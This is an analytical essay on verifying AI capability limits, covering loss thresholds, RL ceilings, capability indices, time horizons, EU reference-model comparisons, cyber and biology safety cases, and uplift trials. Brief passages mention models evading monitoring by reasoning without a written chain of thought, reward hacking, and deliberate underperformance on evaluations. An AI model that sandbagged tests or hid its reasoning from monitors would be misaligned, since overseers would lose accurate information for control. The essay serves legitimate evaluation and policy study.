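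The pace of capability gains has also changed for reasons unrelated to pretraining loss. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance with research. If nostalgebraist is right, reinforcement learning has roughly doubled the pace of two leading companies within two years, and a limit on pretraining loss would not have covered it in either case.

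A loss limit might help to restrict how much a model can do unobserved, even if it cannot restrict how much the model can do in total. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its models could do more tasks without a written chain of thought as their loss fell, and that Kaplan accepts this finding. A model that can work something out without writing down its reasoning is harder to monitor. Using loss to restrict this ability fits the milestone in Pachocki's proposal, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Showing that a loss limit works for this purpose would require a separate calibration against tasks that models perform with written reasoning switched off.

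### Whether the base model limits later training

Pachocki's distinction between creating abilities and bringing them out can be used to answer Kaplan. If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model already contains, then o3 did not exceed the capability of its base, and GPT-4o had just used less of it. A base model with a loss of 0.90 would then have a ceiling on what anyone could get from it, and a regulator could set the loss limit by that ceiling instead of by the scores of finished models.

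The way reinforcement learning works gives this reply some force. A model $\pi$ produces answers $y$, each answer earns a reward $r(y)$, and training moves the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \,\right],$$

which makes rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model never produces a correct answer to a problem, the expression is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It can only strengthen what it already does at least occasionally.

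Researchers test the idea with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance per attempt on 80% of the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. After reinforcement learning, it might have a 60% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% and the base model 4%. With 128 attempts, the trained model solves 50% and the base model nearly 80%. Training makes this model far more reliable but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

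Yue and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. They also assigned reasonably high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce those solutions.

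But a base model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the base models' attempts at hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base on AIME problems even with many attempts.

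### Longer training and new skills

Yue and colleagues tested models that had gone through fairly short reinforcement learning, mostly on one kind of task at a time. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model, which limits how far the trained model can drift, so that progress could continue. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed however many attempts it made, and the trained model succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, extra training added little when the model had many attempts, or even narrowed the range of problems it could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

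The Nvidia experiment started with a model that had already been trained on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, not with a raw base model. It does show that reinforcement learning can still help with a problem when the model initially fails every attempt. Training on easier problems can change how the model approaches harder ones, so it may later produce a solution that it never produced at the start and receive a reward for it.

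*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) shows one way this could happen. The researchers invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that they could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They first taught a model what each function did, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in sequence. The model learned to combine functions and could then handle longer combinations than any it had trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Many useful abilities combine simpler ones, and a base model's loss mainly reflects how well it has learned those simpler abilities.

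In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems the models could solve when the training problems were just beyond their existing ability, but not when they were too easy or too hard. The models could transfer a skill to a new kind of setting only if they had seen that setting in pretraining, though on the order of 1% of the data was enough.

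These findings support a weaker version of Pachocki's view, that later training depends on what the model learned in pretraining, but they do not connect that dependence to loss. Adding a topic that makes up 1% of the training data might determine whether reinforcement learning can later build an ability on it, but would barely change the average loss on general text. Two base models with equal losses could therefore have very different capability limits.

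### What a ceiling would be worth

Even if every ability of a trained model were present in its base model, the base model's ceiling could be far above anything a user could get from the base model directly. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, a base model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that figure to 99% per step, the model completes the task more than once in three attempts. On a strict reading of pass@k, training added no new ability, because the base model could already complete the task given enough attempts. But the change matters for a capability limit, because anybody could now get done a task that almost nobody could before. Pachocki's reply therefore helps only if the regulator sets the loss limit by the ceiling, and never by what base models or past products have been able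 to do.

The ceiling would also have to hold for every kind of post-training. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve, because the model learned new patterns of reasoning from a stronger teacher. A developer could pretrain a model whose loss stays above the permitted minimum, then train it on the outputs of a model whose loss is below that minimum. The student's pretraining loss would be unchanged, since the developer measured it before distillation.

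Developers could use older models to measure how fast the apparent ceiling rises. OpenAI could take the base model behind GPT-4o, apply its best post-training from late 2026 and compare the result with o3's score of 149. Anthropic could do the same with a base model from its 2024 Sonnets. If the old base models gained another 20 points, a loss limit would need a margin of at least 20 points to cover a similar period ahead. Almost no gain would be the best evidence so far that pretraining loss caps what later training can reach. The comparison would have to exclude training on newer models' outputs, which could transfer capabilities from those models.

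## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

Kaplan would rather measure the finished model with a capability index, which reflects gains from reinforcement learning. An index limit of 145 would have stopped o3 but permitted GPT-4.5, while the loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3. IT之家 reports that he also worries that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine the index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model internally to build its successor.

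An index limit covers only the version that somebody tested, so the developer has to measure the index again after every round of post-training.

### Fitting the index

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies Epoch AI's index, give each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and each model $m$ a capability $C_m$. A logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, turns these numbers into a predicted score:

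$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so a program searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

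Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and o3's at 2.51, so the formula predicts scores of 15% and 78%. To place a new model, an analyst runs the calculation backwards:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the score. A score of 60% on this benchmark implies a capability of 2.30. If the same model scores 20% on a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 2.8 and a slope of 3, that result implies 2.34. The fitted capability is a compromise between the two. Two models that took entirely different tests can still appear on one scale, provided enough other models took both sets.

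The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one of Ho's units about 24 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks that METR found a model could complete.

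Anthropic adapted the method for AECI. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes a version fitted to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Private benchmarks can be harder than public ones and are less likely to have leaked into training data, but outsiders can't recompute the result. The internal and public data overlap only sparsely, so the two indices are not directly comparable. They agree closely on older models such as o1, but Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on AECI and 162.5 on the public index. That gap equals about six months of frontier progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. A regulator that set a limit of 165 would therefore prohibit Fable 5 if it used AECI but permit it if it used the public index.

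### Why one number explains so much

One number can summarise dozens of tests because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If $k$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $\rho$, the first component's share of the variation is

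$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

If eight benchmarks have an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, the first principal component explains about 80% of the variance in their standardized scores. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a similar share using standard benchmarks and mostly open models. The first three components together explained about 97%.

In later work by Ho and colleagues, the single capability number fit the scores less well. It explained 71% of the variation on an average benchmark with more than 25 scores, and 81% on one with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical residual would still be around 11 to 13 points.

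These shares also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and skill in a particular domain varies around it with a standard deviation of 5. General capability then explains $400/425$ of the variation in that domain, or 94%. If the sample includes only frontier models, whose general capability has a standard deviation of 4 points, the share drops to $16/41$, or 39%, even though the domain differences are as large as before. Ho and colleagues found their ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, or 5 points on the public scale. The high shares come from comparing strong models with weak ones, but verifying a capability limit requires distinguishing between strong models.

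### What the index leaves out

A model can improve greatly at one ability without its index score rising much. Suppose ten benchmarks are equally difficult and each has a slope of 4. One model scores 50% on all ten, and another scores 50% on nine and 98% on the tenth, which tests chemistry. The second model's average is 54.8%, and the fit puts its capability about 1 point higher on the public scale. Judged on chemistry alone, it would be 23 points higher, or more than a year and a half ahead at the recent pace of progress. The fitting procedure treats the chemistry result as an odd residual, though it might be what a regulator most wanted to know.

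Real models with nearly equal index scores can also differ widely on a particular skill, though less dramatically. The public index gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a score of 143.0. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix faults in real software, OpenAI reported 48.9% for o1 and Anthropic reported 72.5% for Opus 4. The companies used different scaffolds, which may explain part of this gap of about 24 points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which Epoch AI changed only the scaffold, which moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, both well short of 24. A regulator who had tested o1 and concluded that models scoring about 143 were weak programmers would have been wrong about Opus 4.

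The differences between predicted and actual scores follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short of its own. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was general capability, and the second, which he named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

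Specialised models are even harder to measure with a general index. Epoch AI warns that they may score low overall while being very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, scores 95.6, well below the 106.3 of Qwen-7B, a general model with about a fifth as many parameters. A limit based on a general index would be a poor way to detect a model trained mainly on virology.

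Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks should prefer it. But the regulator has to know which domain to worry about before choosing an index, and the domain indices can also exclude the most capable models. For each index, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks, so a model that scored above 95% on every mathematics test would get no mathematics index.

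The choice of benchmarks also determines how much weight each kind of question gets. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the influence, even though the questions are the same. Their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Two regulators could each choose a sensible set of benchmarks and still disagree about which of two models is over the limit.

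### The top of the scale

The formula gives no finite value for a perfect score. The table shows what different scores imply, in points on the public scale, for a benchmark with a slope of 4.

| Score | Implied capability above the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 13 points |
| 95% | 18 points |
| 98% | 23 points |
| 99% | 27 points |
| 99.9% | 41 points |
| 100% | No finite value |

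Near the middle of the curve, raising a benchmark score by one percentage point adds about a quarter of a point to the index. Going from 98% to 99% adds 4 points, which on a 100-question test means making one mistake instead of two.

The software still gives a capability estimate for a model that answers every question correctly. Ho and colleagues keep the estimate finite by penalizing extreme values, and Bayesian methods do something similar with a prior. But for a model beyond the hardest test, the upper end of the estimate comes from the penalty or the prior, because any sufficiently high capability fits the scores equally well.

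Faulty questions cause an error that is harder to notice. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge from 2020, contain mistakes, so Lee puts the highest honest score at around 93%. If MMLU had a slope of 4, the formula would convert 93% to about 15 points above the test's difficulty, even for a model of unlimited ability. An analyst who didn't know about the mistakes would have a precise but false upper bound. Including harder benchmarks in the same fit would correct this, as long as models hadn't reached the highest possible scores on those too.

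The published intervals do get wider towards the frontier. These are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 2.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

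Saturation is probably not the only cause, because Epoch AI fixes the scale at 130 and 150, and uncertainty grows with distance from those two points. Either cause has the same effect for a regulator, whose limit will be somewhere above 150. An interval 6.4 points wide covers about five months of progress, or a factor of 2.4 in METR's task lengths if the old conversion still holds.

Missing or inconsistent data can cause larger errors. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an index of 143.8, but its interval runs up to 157.8, a year of frontier progress above the central estimate. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence would have to treat the model as more capable than GPT-5. The interval also reflects only the scores used in the fit, so if a tester used a weak scaffold or a faulty connection, the whole interval may be too low. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 through 15 hosting companies and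 got scores on one science test ranging from about 80% to less than 40%.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates and a way to compare two models directly. These changes improve the ranking of models, but they can't make up for a lack of difficult benchmark questions.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon ran into this problem in public. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, with the time a human expert needs for the task in place of benchmark difficulty. The 50% horizon is the task length $h$ at which the curve predicts success half the time:

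$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

The longest tasks in the collection take a person about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed some of the hardest. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved its estimate for the model from around 14 hours to 8 or 20.

METR gave its estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as a lower bound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding of "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a span of 2.7 doublings. METR has found that horizons double about every 4.2 months, so the interval covers about 11 months of progress.

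The UK's AI Security Institute had the same trouble with hacking tasks a few weeks later. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly 100% of the longest tasks in the institute's limited suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, success rates would have been too high to calculate a horizon reliably. Restricting a model can keep it within the range of an old test, but the result then applies only to the model under that restriction.

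Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its human programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few good programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. By the time the tasks are ready, models may have caught up again. METR horizons are also missing for many systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record on 62 systems and found horizons for only 26, and for none of the 35 whose weights anyone can download.

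There is a serious argument that these measurements instead overstate what models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's results and extrapolations from index scores suggest. Benchmarks favour clear tasks that a computer can mark over the messy tasks of real work. If Naam is right, a limit based on horizons would be stricter than it looks, which would be wasteful but not dangerous. However, Naam's evidence is about everyday work. Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, have clear goals and quick feedback, and benchmark performance may be a fairer guide to those.

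### When the scale itself moves

When a new test replaces a saturated one, any limit written for the old test needs converting. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task collection. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the new scores against the old was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The conversion is rough because it rests on only seven systems. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 systems measured on both versions, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

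An index reduces saturation because it fits overlapping old and new benchmarks together. Refitting the index can also change a model's score after testing has finished. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 140.5 in an older Epoch AI table and 143.0 in a newer one. A model could therefore go from legal to illegal without anyone changing it. Regulators could prevent this by freezing the index, but a frozen index saturates as models improve.

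Capability indices rank models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a similar index to estimate how fast AI prices had fallen after allowing for quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly affected the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the gaps between them enough to shift the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, against a headline fall of 0.73. A rule that no model may be more capable than a named one needs only the order, while limits on how fast capabilities advance, which Amodei wants, depend on the size of the gaps.

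Ho and colleagues tested how well an index can detect a change in the speed of AI progress. When they simulated a sudden doubling of that speed, their method usually detected it within two or three months. When they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation. That error rate is tolerable for this purpose, but a result from the method would be hard to defend as grounds for halting a company's work.

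### The EU's comparison with a reference model

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already lets developers use benchmark scores to show that one model is no more dangerous than another. Developers can sign the Code as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. It relaxes some requirements, including independent external evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular systemic risk.

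The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer also needs to know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
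2. On relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

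For the scores and the known differences, the developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information.

This is a better use of benchmarks than an index limit. The word "all" in the second condition prevents averaging, so the model with 98% in chemistry would fail the comparison if chemistry were relevant, even though its index is only a point higher. The comparison concerns one risk at a time and depends on which model scores higher, not by how much. It also doesn't require anyone to say how capable the reference model is. If the tester runs both models on the same tests with the same scaffold, some of the tester's mistakes will affect both and partly cancel.

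Saturation can still make this comparison unreliable. If the reference model scores 95% on a 100-question benchmark and the new one scores 98%, the difference is well within random error, but on a benchmark with a slope of 4 it could also represent nearly 6 index points, or about five months of progress. If both score 100%, the second condition holds however far apart their capabilities are. The Code would be stronger if it accepted only benchmarks on which the reference model scores well below the maximum.

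Testing with small token budgets is another weak point, because newer models tend to gain more from large ones. Such a test could show two models as equal when the newer one would do better with more computation. The errors then no longer cancel, and they understate the capability of the model that the rule is supposed to check. Running both models at a large budget on at least a few of the benchmarks would expose the difference. The developer also runs the comparison and benefits from a low score, so it has little reason to look for the budget at which its new model outscores the older one.

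The third condition is meant to cover differences the benchmarks miss, but it includes only those the developer knows about or could reasonably suspect. This is reasonable for a smaller version of an existing model built with the same methods and data, but it is a much weaker safeguard for a model trained in a new way, even if every score matches. A model that clearly advances the frontier in the relevant domain should fail the second condition if the benchmarks are not saturated, and its developer then has to assess the risk in full.

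## Proxy tasks for one named dangerous capability

The EU's comparison helps only when a new model is no more capable than an older one whose risk somebody has already accepted. The developer of a more capable model has to show directly that the model cannot give the help that a limit is meant to prevent. This is easiest for one capability named in advance, such as helping an amateur hack a power company, because assessors can ask people who do similar work which parts are hard.

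The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to do this. In a bottleneck assessment, the assessor identifies a step that an attacker can't skip and tests whether people can complete it with the model's help. For example, if experts think that amateurs who want a biological weapon usually fail in the laboratory, the assessor tests whether the model helps amateurs carry out laboratory procedures. The second way is the simulated attack with novices described earlier, which doesn't depend on the experts having picked the right bottleneck.

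Testing a single step can be enough because an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does:

$$P(\text{attack}) \le \min_i P(\text{step}_i).$$

If an amateur using the model has a 2% chance of completing one necessary laboratory step, the whole attack has at most a 2% chance of succeeding, however good the model's advice on the other steps. This limit doesn't cover attackers who can avoid the step by buying the result or hiring a specialist, and those routes add to the total probability.

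### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) lay out the full argument that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards. They break this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test, and attach "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

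The template first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For familiar attacks, the developer describes threat scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The risk is that the model makes this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level of skill up.

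No one can test this on a real power grid, so the template substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The developer measures how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search, and sets a pass mark that separates the two groups. If the model, or a non-expert using it, stays below the apprentice's level on both sets, the developer concludes that the model can't provide the dangerous help.

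Every link needs an assumption. The table adds a few objections to those that Goemans and colleagues raise.

| Link | Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Monitoring after release will catch new kinds in time | Harm may spread faster than the developer reacts |
| Threat scenarios | A model that can't help with the easiest serious attack can't help with harder ones | Governments keep some attack methods secret; a model's abilities may be uneven |
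| Necessary steps | The attacker has to find and exploit a software flaw | A stolen password may be enough |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the exercises would also fail at the real thing | The developer may choose exercises that its model does badly on |
| Pass mark | The scores separate a non-expert from an apprentice | Volunteers may be less determined than real attackers |
| Test setup | The test includes the most dangerous way of using the model | A skilled attacker may build an autonomous agent instead of chatting |
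| Elicitation | The testers got as much from the model as the attacker would | A state may have private training data or unpublished techniques |
| Honest effort | The model did not deliberately underperform | Fine-tuning may fail to bring out a hidden ability |

The claims in the template are either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to them. If each of the eight assumptions has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all eight hold is $0.95^8$, or 66%. At 99% each, it is 92%. If an assumption is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, but this doesn't mean the model is dangerous. A regulator who wants 95% confidence from this argument needs each assumption to be much more than 95% certain.

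The assumption about threat scenarios is probably the most fragile for current models. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest scenarios, because they think a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. That would follow if every model acquired abilities in the same order as people do, but a model could be a poor tutor for beginners and still save an expert weeks of work on a difficult attack. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template mostly concerns how skilled attackers become, and that AI could also do harm by making ordinary attacks more frequent.

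*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a companion paper, sketches an inability argument as a set of "red lines" with evidence that the system crosses none of them, and cautions that such a case might not be sufficient even for near-term systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that engineers in other industries maintain the safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service, a practice the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. An AI developer who files the case at release and never updates it will miss later improvements in scaffolding.

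### The margin and a test that models suddenly passed

Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative pass marks to allow for better elicitation after the test. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the exercises without the model, and users are likely to add 12 points to the model's score with better tools and larger budgets. The developer should then require a score below 28%. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. A 12-point margin would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold.

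A margin also needs a test on which scores rise gradually. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the network in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A limit based on whether models could solve Zero Energy would have given no warning before GPT-6 Astra succeeded.

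Measuring how far a model gets through a task is more informative than recording only whether it succeeds. ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks, measures how far a model progresses through the stages of exploiting a software flaw. An assessor can then see that a model is partway there, though the remaining stages may not be equally hard. A single benchmark still leaves much uncertainty. When the US standards agency NIST estimated the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from ExploitBench alone, the confidence interval was wider than for models it had tested on more tasks.

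Zero Energy also shows why a proxy can be good evidence of danger but poor evidence of safety, or the reverse. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. No human defenders were watching, one Windows security feature was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These advantages make GPT-6.2's success weaker evidence that it could attack a real company, but they make GPT-5.6's failure stronger evidence that it could not, since it failed even with them. In other ways the network was harder than many real ones, because it had no careless staff or neglected old software. So GPT-5.6's failure doesn't show that it would fail against an ordinary company, and AISI notes that better scaffolding or a human guide could improve any of the results.

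The best proxy for setting an upper bound is easier than the real task in every way that matters, because failing it is strong evidence that the model can't do the real task. But models pass easy proxies early, and the assessor then needs more realistic tests, which cost more and are harder to interpret.

### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic reached this point with biological weapons in May 2025. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. A model at the threshold needed safeguards called ASL-3, which include stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic explained that it also had to apply these safeguards if it had not yet determined that a model was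 "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 included biology benchmarks, probing by outside experts and a trial with human participants. The Claude 4 system card describes the trial, in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Uplift, the ratio of assisted to unassisted scores, was therefore about 2.5 for Opus 4. Other results were less alarming. For example, Opus 4 fell short on a task that required designing DNA that would both assemble correctly and get past DNA-synthesis companies' screening.

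The trial was too small to settle how much Opus 4 helped. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the card gives a spread of 13 points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. If those figures are standard deviations and each group had nine members, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. A regulator could read 1.7 as modest help and 3.7 as a serious problem.

Anthropic could no longer rely on comparison with an older model either. It had judged that Opus 4's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger safeguards, but Opus 4 showed "clearly superior performance" on the key evaluations. Anthropic never concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and said it might relax them if further testing showed that they were unnecessary.

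This worked reasonably well because Anthropic could respond to the uncertainty by adding safeguards and still sell the model. Under a capability limit that prohibits models above a threshold, a regulator with the same evidence would have had to either block a model that might have been below the limit or permit one that might have been above it.

Other developers and later models followed the same pattern. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It made a similar precautionary decision about hacking for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Developers could still use the inability argument for weaker models, and Anthropic released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 under its ordinary safeguards in October 2025. A month later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus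 4.5 was below the next biological threshold, which concerns help to more capable groups, but warned that it was getting harder to reach such conclusions confidently.

When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it gave biology as an example of the problem. Its models passed many of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, and slower studies might not finish before more capable models replaced the ones under study.

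Hacking tests have followed a similar course. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on a benchmark called CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed frontier models have since begun to score above zero. A developer who based an inability case on the 0% result would have had to rewrite it within a year.

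### Measuring help to people

The most direct way to test whether a model helps amateurs is to give it to them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. The paper's main measure is the uplift ratio that Anthropic used.

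The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. In Anthropic's trial the unassisted group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the assisted group would have given a ratio of only 4. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and their example is a fivefold uplift, which that trial could not have shown. The ratio is infinite when nobody in the unassisted group succeeds, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new capability possible. But an infinite ratio may only reflect a small group, because if ten unassisted people all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

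Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed published trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found groups that were too small, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. They argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter. For success rates $p_1$ without the model and $p_2$ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

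$$n \approx 13 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 76 people per group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 715, which is impractical if each person needs weeks in a laboratory. A trial that finds "no significant difference" may just have had too few people, so researchers who claim safety should test for it directly, by showing that the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

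### Paper tests and laboratory results

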